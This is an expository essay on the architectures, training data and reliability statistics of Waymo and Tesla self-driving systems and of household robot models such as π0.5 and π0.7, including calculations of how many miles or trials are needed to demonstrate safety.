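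The car also has a detailed map of the street, which Waymo made before it opened the service there. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo said it treats the map as one more input, like a sensor. Because the map covers the permanent layout, the onboard computer can use its computing power for whatever is new, such as the van.

A second network, the decoder, then predicts what everyone on the road will do. One way of doing this is MotionLM, which Waymo researchers published in 2023 and Vanhoucke summarised in his slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. MotionLM represents a path through traffic as a series of small movements, much as a sentence is a series of words. A network much like a language model predicts the next movement of several road users together, so a cyclist's predicted path can depend on whether a car gives way.

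The decoder also generates a path for the car itself, which might have it slow down and stay behind the cyclist until the van is past. A separate layer of software then checks this path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it if it would take the car too close to the bicycle.

Waymo also has a slower component, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text together and was trained using Google's Gemini. Waymo found such models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space, so this one sends hints to the rest of the system. It would add little in the case of the cyclist. Waymo's example of where it helps is a vehicle on fire, where the car should turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear.

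Tesla uses a different design, which its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a talk at a computer-vision conference in June 2026. The car has cameras but no lidar, radar or detailed map. One large neural network takes in video, sound, the car's motion and the navigation route, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Engineers call this an end-to-end design because no programmer has to specify what one stage passes to the next.

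Elluswamy estimates that seven cameras and 30 seconds of history produce about two billion tokens, or small units of data, which the network must reduce to two. With so much input, it can easily learn a false connection, such as one between shaking branches and the need to brake. To counter this, Tesla collects unusual events from its customers' cars and trains the network on them. Elluswamy showed a driverless Tesla taxi swerving around cyclists who had fallen into its path, and said that nobody had programmed this behaviour.

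### How different the two designs are

| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Map | Detailed map made in advance | Navigation map |
| Learned part | A few large networks, which Waymo can train together | One large network |
| Check while driving | A separate layer that can block a path | Two copies of the network that check each other |

Waymo argues against a purely end-to-end system on the grounds that nobody can tell in advance how it will fail. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. Elluswamy argues that dividing up the work loses information at each boundary, and that many of the necessary judgements are too subtle to write down. He gives the example of a deep puddle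 on an empty road, where a rule against entering the oncoming lane would send the car through the water, while a sensible driver would go around it.

In practice, the designs have become more similar. Waymo no longer uses separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and it can now pass training signals through the whole chain of networks. Tesla trains its single network to also output road boundaries, traffic lights and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, so that engineers can find out why it made a mistake. The companies still disagree about the lidar, the map and the independent check.

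The disagreement over lidar is the most famous of these, but it probably has the least to do with general AI. Lidar only replaces one kind of inference, judging distance from images, which many animals manage without anything like general intelligence. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* gives Tesla's reasoning for doing without it: people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car should manage with cameras and enough computing. Human driving shows that cameras are enough for a human-level brain, but not that they are enough for the networks Tesla has now.

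The map is more important, because it is knowledge of one place. A driver who has memorised every junction in Phoenix is less impressive than one who copes equally well in a strange town. Waymo's posts report no results for its cars without the map, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars' performance depends on it. Crash rates also measure the learned driver together with the checking software that can overrule it, so outsiders can't tell from them which of the two prevented a crash.

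Tesla has the stronger case that its system works in places nobody has prepared for it. Elluswamy said that the first version released in China was trained without any Chinese data. In one clip, a car meets another on a narrow mountain road and reverses a long way until there is room for the other car to pass. But customers recorded these clips with a driver ready to take over, and a failure rate can't be estimated from a selection of good drives. At the time of the talk, about 1.3 million vehicles worldwide had the supervised software, while Tesla's taxis ran with nobody in the car in three Texas cities. The supervised cars provide the evidence that the system works in many places, but neither group shows that it can do so unsupervised.

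Waymo and Tesla also train networks that simulate the world. Replaying a recording is of limited use for testing because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the car. A learned simulator generates what the sensors would register next from the current scene and the car's action, so other vehicles can react. Waymo (2026) introduced such a simulator, which continues a real encounter with a wrong-way driver in synthetic camera and lidar images. Elluswamy said that Tesla trains its simulator on the same data as the driving network, with the inputs and outputs rearranged. He also showed it producing video for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

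These are world models in LeCun's sense, but he wanted machines to plan with them in unfamiliar situations. Waymo and Tesla describe using theirs to train and test their driving systems beforehand. The method, which Tesla has extended from cars to a humanoid robot, is more general than a car's ability to work out what to do on the road.

### Whether language models improve driving

If knowledge from text and web images made cars drive better, that would tie driving closely to general AI, because the same knowledge helps with thousands of other tasks. Waymo says its Gemini-trained component helps in situations far outside the driving data. Its main example, besides the burning vehicle, is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash.

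This is plausible, but neither post gives a measurement. The obvious test would be to train the system twice, once starting from Gemini and once from scratch, and compare the two on rare events. Waymo may well have done this privately.

MotionLM uses the architecture of language models but needs no knowledge of language. Vanhoucke says that it performs better with more data, a larger network and more computation when it runs. Language models improve in the same three ways, so one method of learning works in both fields, much as deep learning spread from object recognition to language. But a car could benefit from this method without having any of a language model's common sense.

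Robot researchers have gone further and run the experiment that is missing for cars.

### How a robot puts the cup in the sink

A robot that obeys the instruction "put the cup in the sink" probably runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction into movements. RT-2 is one such model, and two of the best documented are π0.5 (April 2025) and π0.7 (April 2026), both from Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco. In October, π0.7 was still the latest model on the company's list of releases.

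*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot with two arms, simple two-fingered grippers and four cameras. The model that controls it starts as a vision-language model already trained on data from the web. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. The model converts the words of the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints in a similar way. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then processes all these numbers together.

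Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink" and a view of the kitchen, the model first writes a smaller step as text, such as "pick up the cup". It then uses that step as its new instruction and generates the next second of movement, divided into 50 time steps. Each time step has 18 or 19 numbers that set targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, and simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets. The robot has no separate software for planning a path or avoiding collisions, so in this respect its design is closer to Tesla's than to Waymo's.

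The robot can look again before it finishes a chunk. In *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the robots carried out 15 or 25 of the 50 steps and then generated a new chunk from fresh images. On most of the robots that means a new plan every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so if a child moves the cup, the next chunk can aim for its new position. The arm keeps moving while the model calculates the next chunk, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds in training to help each chunk join smoothly onto the last.

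π0.7 can also work from a picture of its goal. A separate image generator takes the current view and the words "pick up the cup", and draws how the scene should look a few seconds later, with the gripper closed on the cup. The robot then moves so as to make the cameras match the drawing. The generator draws a new one after four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.

Other robots look less often. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid running one of Google DeepMind's models completed 1.6 seconds of movement before planning again, while a separate learned controller kept it balanced.

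### Flow matching

π0.5 generates movements using flow matching, a method that some image generators also use. It starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into a sensible movement.

Random numbers are useful because there is usually more than one good way to do something. Suppose the people who trained the robot grasped the cup from the left (−1) half the time and from the right (+1) the other half. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would output 0, halfway between the two, and the robot would knock the cup over. Flow matching can learn both options. In this simple case, a random starting number below zero leads to −1 and one above zero leads to +1.

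In training, the network sees a recorded movement with noise mixed in, and learns the direction from the movement to the noise. The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

E ‖ (ω − a) − f(x, o, ℓ) ‖², where x = τa + (1 − τ)ω.

- a is a chunk of movement that a robot actually made, as a list of numbers.
- ω is a list of random numbers of the same length, drawn from a normal distribution.
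- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 the mixture x is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement.
- o is what the robot observes, meaning its camera images and joint positions.
- ℓ is the instruction in words.
- f is the network's output, its estimate of ω − a.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared length of the error, and E is the average over many recordings, random draws and values of τ.

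To produce a new movement, the robot's computer draws random numbers and sets τ to 0. The network estimates the direction towards the noise, and the computer moves x a small step in the opposite direction: new x = x − δ × f(x, o, ℓ), where δ is the step size. π0.7 takes five such steps, and π0.5 takes ten, so its δ is 0.1.

The alternative is to turn movements into tokens and predict them one after another, as a language model predicts words. Black and colleagues found that a model learns faster this way but generates movements too slowly for a moving robot. They therefore trained π0.5 with tokens first and added flow matching in a second stage. In that stage, they trained the model to minimize the error in predicting text and movement tokens plus 10 times the flow-matching error above.

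The same procedure could be used for objects other than cups, and even for systems other than robots. But the mathematics would be the same for a robot that had memorised one kitchen, so tests are needed to show whether a model is general.

### What happens when researchers take data away

*π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own account of its model, gives the results of ablations, which are experiments in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure what gets worse. The researchers removed one source of π0.5's training data at a time. They then put the robot in kitchens it had never seen and told it to move one of five objects into a drawer or sink. Some tests used familiar types of object, such as cups and scissors, and others used types missing from the robot training data, such as a funnel and safety goggles.

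| Data removed from training | Success, familiar types of object | Success, new types of object | Chose the right object, new types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Captions, questions and answers, and other web data | 82% | 74% | 80% |
| Other kinds of robot, mostly in laboratories | 67% | 49% | 67% |
| Stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% | 33% |

The two sets of tests used different objects and tasks, so scores can be compared only within each column, and the higher score for new types doesn't mean that novelty made the job easier. Without web data, the robot did just as well with familiar types of object but worse with new ones, probably because it had learned from the web what objects such as funnels look like. Data from other robots mattered in every case. Without data from stationary robots in other homes, the robot chose the right new object only 33%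 of the time, not far above the roughly 20% it would score by ignoring the instruction.

On longer cleaning tasks, Black and colleagues found no statistically significant loss from removing web data, though the data did help the model choose which step to do next. They also tried using GPT-4 to choose the steps. It had far more knowledge about the world than the small model inside π0.5, and they gave it a description of the task and a list of common steps, but it did worst of all the options they tested. A robot evidently needs general knowledge in a form that fits what its body can do. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might choose much better.

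Another experiment varied the number of homes in the wheeled robots' training data from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar rooms generally rose with the number of homes, and at 104 it was about as good as that of a model that had trained in the test rooms. A model trained only on data from the test rooms, without the other sources, did much worse. These results are what one would hope to find if the robot was learning something general. However, the tasks, such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed, were in the training data, so the experiment tested new places and gives little evidence about new tasks.

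Earlier and later studies also found that variety in training helps. In *OpenVLA* (2024), a model did worse on every kind of generalisation when it trained without a large collection of data from many robots. *OmniAct* (2026) varied the number of computer-generated robot bodies in training. Halving the number lowered success by 6.5%, and cutting it to 100,000, an eighth of the total, lowered it by 26.8%. Ai and colleagues tried to separate variety from quantity by training one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on short tasks that were new to it.

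More data can also make a model worse. This sometimes happened when Ai and colleagues added slower and clumsier examples of laundry folding and the model had no way to distinguish good examples from bad. When each example was labelled with its speed and quality, the model improved as the data grew, even though the average quality of the data fell. People supplied many of those labels, so the robot's generality still depends on a lot of human preparation.

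### New bodies and new jobs

The best evidence of transfer in π0.7 comes from folding shirts. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding with small, light arms. Ai and colleagues then ran the model on a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms that had no folding data, and it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. The small robot's operators had usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large arms, the model lowered the gripper vertically, which suited those arms' reach, so it was doing more than replaying the recorded motions.

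For comparison, ten experienced operators folded shirts with the large arms by remote control, also for the first time, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is a fair test of switching to a new robot body, but it doesn't show that the robot folds laundry as well as a person, because the operators were working through awkward machinery and could all have folded the shirt by hand.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot trying to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a job for which nobody had collected demonstrations. When simply told to load the potato, the robot made a reasonable attempt but had a few false starts and did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the model that chooses the next step. After that, the robot could do the job without a coach, having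 learned the sequence from words alone, with no new recordings of movement.

Physical Intelligence searched the training data for anything that could have taught the robot about air fryers. It found two episodes in which a robot pushed a fryer's basket shut or put the basket on a counter, and some data from another laboratory's robot arm. These looked quite unlike the new task, but Ai and colleagues say the collection is too large for them to be certain which tasks are new. They report that success is often above 90% on tasks from the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

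Google DeepMind's newest robot models provide limited evidence about learning speed, which LeCun treats as the real sign of progress in his comparison with a teenage driver. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that a version small enough to run on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed body in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Her announcement includes no ablations and no success rates for the adapted robots, so it isn't clear how well they work. If they work well, this resembles a teenager learning to drive in twenty hours, because in both cases most of the learning happened earlier.

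The model that Parada describes is related to other robot and driving models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that its model derives from Gemma, Google's family of smaller general-purpose models. π0.7 also starts from a Gemma model, and Waymo trained the slower component of its driving system with Gemini. A better general model from Google could therefore improve both cars and robots, which is one reason not to count them as independent signs of progress.

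### Touch and hardware

Some roboticists think the main obstacle to general manipulation has little to do with intelligence. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that the obstacle is a lack of touch data. Companies hope humanoid robots will learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, but Brooks objects that videos don't record what the fingers feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people whose fingertips have been numbed fumble badly when lighting a match. Brooks argues that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures well, and that they have no comparable tradition for touch.

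A recent experiment supports part of this argument. In *ζ0* (2026), humanoids predict what their cameras and body measurements will show next, and use the predictions to act. Removing the body predictions lowered average success by 6.4 percentage points on one base model and 2.1 on another. On the first, success fell most, by 10 to 13.3 points, in tasks with a lot of contact and whole-body coordination, such as boxing and moving a box. It did not fall for opening a door or sitting on a sofa. Images from a robot's head evidently miss some information about contact. Body measurements recovered some of it even though they don't come from fingertip sensors, which suggests that a robot may not need skin like ours for every task.

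The Physical Intelligence robots are more direct evidence against Brooks' argument. Ai and colleagues list camera images and joint positions as the inputs for π0.7, with no touch sensors, and its grippers have two fingers. It can still peel vegetables, make espresso and fold boxes. Cameras on the wrists may partly make up for the lack of touch, since they can show cloth bunching or a carrot slipping. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can tie knots and seal a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand, though she says its precision and speed are still short of human dexterity. Brooks' argument looks too strong as a claim about household tasks in general, but it may hold for jobs such as finding a key at the bottom of a bag, where a camera can see almost nothing.

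A robot's body can also cause failures in more obvious ways. Black and colleagues mention cupboards that their robot struggled to open, and an arm that blocked the camera's view of the spill it was wiping. Having a skilled person steer the same robot remotely can help separate hardware problems from software problems. If the person fails as often as the software does, the software is probably not what limits the robot. The shirt experiment suggests this, although the operators had no chance to practise and would surely have improved if they had.

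The people with numb fingertips were as intelligent as before. If poor hands and missing touch sensors are what keep robots from doing housework, the absence of capable household robots is weak evidence that general AI is far away, and a breakthrough in sensors could make such robots possible without bringing general AI any closer.

### The shortage of data

The other proposed bottleneck is data. Language models could learn from text already on the web, but there was no comparable record of the forces and joint angles involved in household chores. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in a 2025 article in *Science Robotics* that robots face a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model.

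Self-driving cars have much more training data than robots. Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reports that the company's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. If that means driving around the clock, it is more than four million hours a day. The wheeled robots that π0.5 controlled had contributed about 400 hours of household data, which the Tesla fleet would match in roughly eight seconds. Most of Tesla's driving is uneventful and of little use for training, so the real difference is smaller, but still very large. Car companies get data from their customers' ordinary driving, while robot companies usually have to pay people to operate the robot arms.

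Robot-learning researchers reply that the missing data does not all have to come from the robot being trained. In the first stage of π0.5's training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework, and the ablations show that much of the model's performance depended on those sources. Physical Intelligence researchers Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg stress the variety of data over its quantity in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. They doubt that simulation alone can supply the missing data, since simulated objects don't capture all the complications of real ones.

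Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work. Waymo has followed roughly this path. It began with data from human drivers, and it says it now has far more driverless miles than human-driven ones. Software picks out the moments when a car drove badly, engineers generate better alternatives, and the system trains on those before it goes back on the road.

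The same loop could produce excellent household robots within a few years of their first useful jobs. It would also make them harder to interpret, because outsiders would struggle to tell whether the robots' skill came from understanding or from a very large stock of recordings.

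## How many miles or trials it takes to show reliability

Suppose a company's driverless cars have covered ten million miles without killing anyone. People in the United States drive about 91 million miles for every death on the road, so ordinary drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering ten million miles without a death. A clean record is good evidence of reliability only when it is long enough that a less reliable machine would probably have failed. The same applies to a robot that has loaded 20 dishwashers without breaking a plate.

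### Miles without a death

Let r be the failure rate per mile that testers want to rule out. If failures are independent and the rate is constant, a car with that rate gets through n miles without a failure with probability (1 − r)^n, which for small r is very nearly e^(−rn). For a confidence of C, the testers need n to be so large that this probability is only 1 − C. Solving e^(−rn) = 1 − C gives

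n = −ln(1 − C) / r.

To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per million miles, a car has to drive about three million miles without a failure. The multiplier is −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. They used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes n about 275 million miles. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, and 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

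The answer has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, puts the fatality rate for 2025 at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts it at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would give 303 million. But winter rates tend to be low (in 2014 the rate was also 0.99 in the first quarter, and 1.08 for the full year), so the annual figure is better to use.

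A clean record of this length shows only that a car is no deadlier than average. Showing that it is somewhat safer takes far longer. Let h be the human death rate and suppose the car's true rate is 20% lower. Over n miles, the expected gap between the two counts is 0.2hn, while the car's own count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.8hn). For 95% confidence the gap has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, so

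n = 1.645² × 0.8 / (0.2² × h) ≈ 54 / h.

Human drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, and a test to show that a car is 20% safer would take about five billion miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars roughly 225 years, a figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the RAND study. A car that was in fact 20% safer would still pass this test only about half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% takes about 11 billion miles.

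### Deaths in Waymo's record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the car), almost exactly the distance the formula requires. If nobody had died, Waymo could have shown with 94.9% confidence that its death rate was below the human average. But its cars were in two fatal crashes during that period, and in a third in August.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. An SUV travelling at extreme speed hit the car behind an empty Waymo that had stopped in traffic, pushing that car into the Waymo, according to Waymo's report to the regulator, reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A person in one of the other vehicles died. Police arrested the driver who allegedly caused the pile-up (KTVU, *Tesla driver arrested after 1 killed in 7-car crash in San Francisco*). He has pleaded not guilty to manslaughter, according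 to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision* (2025).

In September 2025, an 18-year-old motorcyclist collided with a turning Waymo in Tempe, Arizona. Seconds later, a Chevrolet Camaro struck him and its driver left the scene, according to Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025). Waymo reported that its car was slowing with its turn signal on and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The Camaro's driver is charged with failing to stop, which does not settle who caused the first collision.

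The third death was in Dallas, where an SUV struck a pedestrian, who was thrown into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of the records, adds that the Waymo car was empty and that Waymo reported contact at about 5 miles an hour. This death doesn't belong in the calculation because it happened after June and Dallas is not one of the five areas where the 271.3 million miles were driven.

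Reyes found nothing in the records to establish that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths. That fits the police accounts, although much of the detail about what the Waymos did comes from the company.

Each death in the record raises the distance needed to rule out the human average.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to rule out 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
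| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

With two deaths, Waymo has driven less than half the distance it needs. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths on average, and two or fewer 43% of the time by chance. The record does rule out a rate above about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national average.

The zero-failure formula could apply again if we count only deaths that Waymo's cars caused, since there may be none. But the human rate must then also leave out deaths that no driver caused, such as those where a pedestrian was to blame. If drivers caused 80% of US road deaths (an invented share), the confidence would be about 91%. That would be encouraging, but it also depends on findings of fault that no court has made.

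The national average is a crude comparison. It includes rural highways, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. It also measures deaths per mile, whereas the Waymo figure is the number of its cars involved in fatal crashes. A crash between two human drivers that kills one person involves two cars, so the human rate would be higher on Waymo's measure. But the comparison also favors Waymo in one way, because its cars have no driver who could be killed and often no passengers. Waymo has published a human benchmark for fatal crashes but does not yet report its own results against it, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

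Waymo also has evidence that doesn't depend on miles driven. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software would reduce deaths, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause.

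### Why injuries give an answer sooner

The distance needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so common failures take fewer miles to measure than rare ones. In the RAND study, human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. Showing a 20% improvement in injuries therefore takes about 70 million miles, compared with five billion for deaths. Waymo passed that distance long ago and can report a large, statistically significant reduction in injury crashes.

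Waymo uses a school exam to explain why a few hundred million miles can be compared with the trillions that Americans drive every year. In a district where 30% of pupils fail the exam, a class of 20 with ten failures could still be an ordinary class that had bad luck, but if only one pupil fails, the difference is statistically significant. Comparing the class with a whole state instead of the district changes almost nothing, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class having only 20 pupils. Statistical significance therefore depends mainly on the size of the difference and the number of events in the smaller group.

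Injury data can show whether driverless cars reduce deaths only if injuries and deaths fall together, and they might not. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A fault like that could drown a passenger without first causing a run of minor injuries. Deaths are still likely to fall, because driverless cars largely remove speeding, drink and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes, but the injury figures don't establish by how much.

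### New software and new cities

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after incidents with stopped school buses, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates crashes. The flooding recall five months later covered two generations of the driving system. The 271.3 million miles therefore combine the records of many software versions, some of which are no longer in use.

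A strict tester would restart the count of miles after every update. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) puts Waymo's total at 170 million miles in December 2025, which leaves about 101 million for the first half of 2026. No fatal crash appears in the records for those six months. Those miles alone would show with only 67% confidence that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate, and even that figure is too high, because choosing a starting date after the last death biases the result in Waymo's favor.

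Restarting the count from zero after every update is too strict, though. An update that teaches a car to stay behind a school bus probably leaves its handling of cyclists much as it was. Waymo pools data from all its releases, and points out that safety researchers also pool data on emergency brakes from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but it is weaker support for a prediction about next month's release, which might have a fault that no earlier version had.

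A new city raises the same problem. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June. Even without a death, those miles alone would show with only 9% confidence that the cars' death rate is below the human average. People who trust the cars in Atlanta are mostly relying on their record in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. That reliance is justified to the extent that the software's skill is general. If the software depended on memorised streets, its reliability would have to be shown again in each city.

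### Trials of robots

Robot researchers count attempts instead of miles, and often have only a few dozen. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20. The obvious estimate is 90%, but quite different success rates could easily have produced the same result. If the true rate is p, the chance of at least 18 successes is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰.

A robot with a true success rate of about 68% would succeed at least 18 times in 20 trials only 2.5% of the time. One with a true rate of about 99% would succeed 18 times or fewer, also only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from 68% to 99%, a range that includes both robots that fail almost a third of the time and fairly dependable ones.

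Small tests are also poor at ranking robots. Suppose one robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts and another in 15 of 20. Two equally reliable robots with the same combined total of 33 successes would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the first robot is better. Researchers need about 100 attempts with each robot to have a good chance of telling one that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 75% of the time.

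Even 20 successes in 20 attempts show only, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 86%. The table gives how many attempts without a failure are needed to show higher rates, and how long they would take, assuming five minutes each.

| Success rate to show | Attempts without a failure | Time at five minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 25 hours |
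| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

All these figures assume that attempts are independent. Attempts in the same kitchen aren't, because a robot that can't open one stiff drawer will fail at it every time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per kitchen and ρ measures how alike the results within a kitchen are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different kitchens) to 1 (identical).

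If a robot makes ten attempts in each of ten kitchens and ρ is 0.3, an illustrative value, the 100 attempts are worth about 27 independent ones. Making 100 attempts in each kitchen, for a total of 1,000, raises that only to about 33, whereas one attempt in each of 100 kitchens is worth the full 100. A company that wants to show that its robot works in unfamiliar homes therefore needs to test it in many homes, and can't make up for having too few by running more trials in each.

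### Chores with many steps

Small errors add up over a chore with many steps. If the steps are independent, a robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes a ten-step chore about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes only about 60% of the time.

Small tests of single steps are nearly useless for predicting how often a robot will complete a whole chore. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at a step, its true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If a chore takes ten such steps, the robot might finish it anywhere from 2% to 90% of the time. To learn how often a robot can clear a table, researchers should test it on the whole task.

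Suppose the robot that gets 95% of steps right could recover as well as the one in the earlier example, which detected 90% of its errors and repaired 80% of those. It would then finish the chore 87% of the time, nearly as often as a robot that gets 99% of steps right but can't recover from errors.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose a robot's camera is well calibrated on half of its days, when every step works, and slightly off on the other half, when 90% of steps work. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the robot finishes 67% of its ten-step chores, compared with 60% if failures were independent, because the errors are concentrated on the bad days. Dependence also makes retries less likely to work, since whatever caused the first attempt to fail will often cause the second to fail too.

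### The cost of another nine

Engineers describe reliability by counting nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes about the same amount of work. If he is right, improving a demonstration from 90% to 99.9% takes about twice as much work as reaching 90% did. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there, which works out to around two years for each.

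How much work each extra nine takes depends on how quickly the remaining kinds of failure become rarer. Suppose each kind is 80% as common as the one before it, and engineers fix the most common first. Every ten or so fixes then remove 90% of the remaining failures, so each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy says. But if the second kind is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on, engineers need about 6 fixes in total to reach the first nine, 61 to reach the second and over 600 to reach the third. Rare situations on the road may be closer to this second pattern, in which case later nines would take more work than Karpathy's rule predicts. A more general system could avoid this problem, because one improvement in its understanding might fix hundreds of kinds of failure together.

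Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many attempts to prove, even when it is no harder to achieve. Showing 90% reliability with 95% confidence takes 29 attempts without a failure, 99% takes 299, and 99.9% takes 2,995. Engineers also have to find a failure before they can fix it, and as failures become rarer, a fleet of the same size takes longer to find the next one. To keep improving at a steady pace, a company has to expand its fleet or its simulations as fast as its failure rate falls.

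Waymo's record allows a rough test of how fast its cars are gaining nines of reliability. Understanding AI reports the company's estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through the end of 2025, and the figure through June 2026 is also 82%. If the cars had gained a full nine at the start of 2026, the 101 million miles since then would have raised the cumulative figure to about 88%. So Waymo did not gain a nine on this measure in those six months, which is unsurprising if each nine takes about two years. Injury crashes are also a poor measure of the software's progress, because other drivers' mistakes caused most of the serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, and better software can do little to stop a car from hitting a stopped Waymo from behind. A proper test of Karpathy's rule would need a count of the software's own errors over several years and a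 record of the engineering effort spent on removing them.

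## Tests of robot manipulation in unfamiliar places

In September 2026 the American company Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 homes they had never entered, where they completed 56% of the chores they attempted. Over roughly the next six weeks, a team based mainly in Singapore tried eight AI systems on robots at 124 sites, and none completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. The gap has several causes, including the different robots and models used in the two tests. Another cause, which matters a great deal for judging generality, is that Figure had trained its robots for three particular chores, while the operators in the other test made up a new task every time.

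### Three chores in thirty homes

Figure rented the homes around San Francisco Bay and collected no training data in them. Its robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. These tasks are reasonable tests of manipulation. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, which describes an earlier model, points out that objects in a living room can lie anywhere, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape as the robot handles them.

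Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores, according to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. To pass at tidying, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Towels had to be completely folded and in the basket, and the bedding had to lie flat, with the pillows and the corners of the duvet in the top third of the bed. An attempt also failed if a person stepped in even once for safety.

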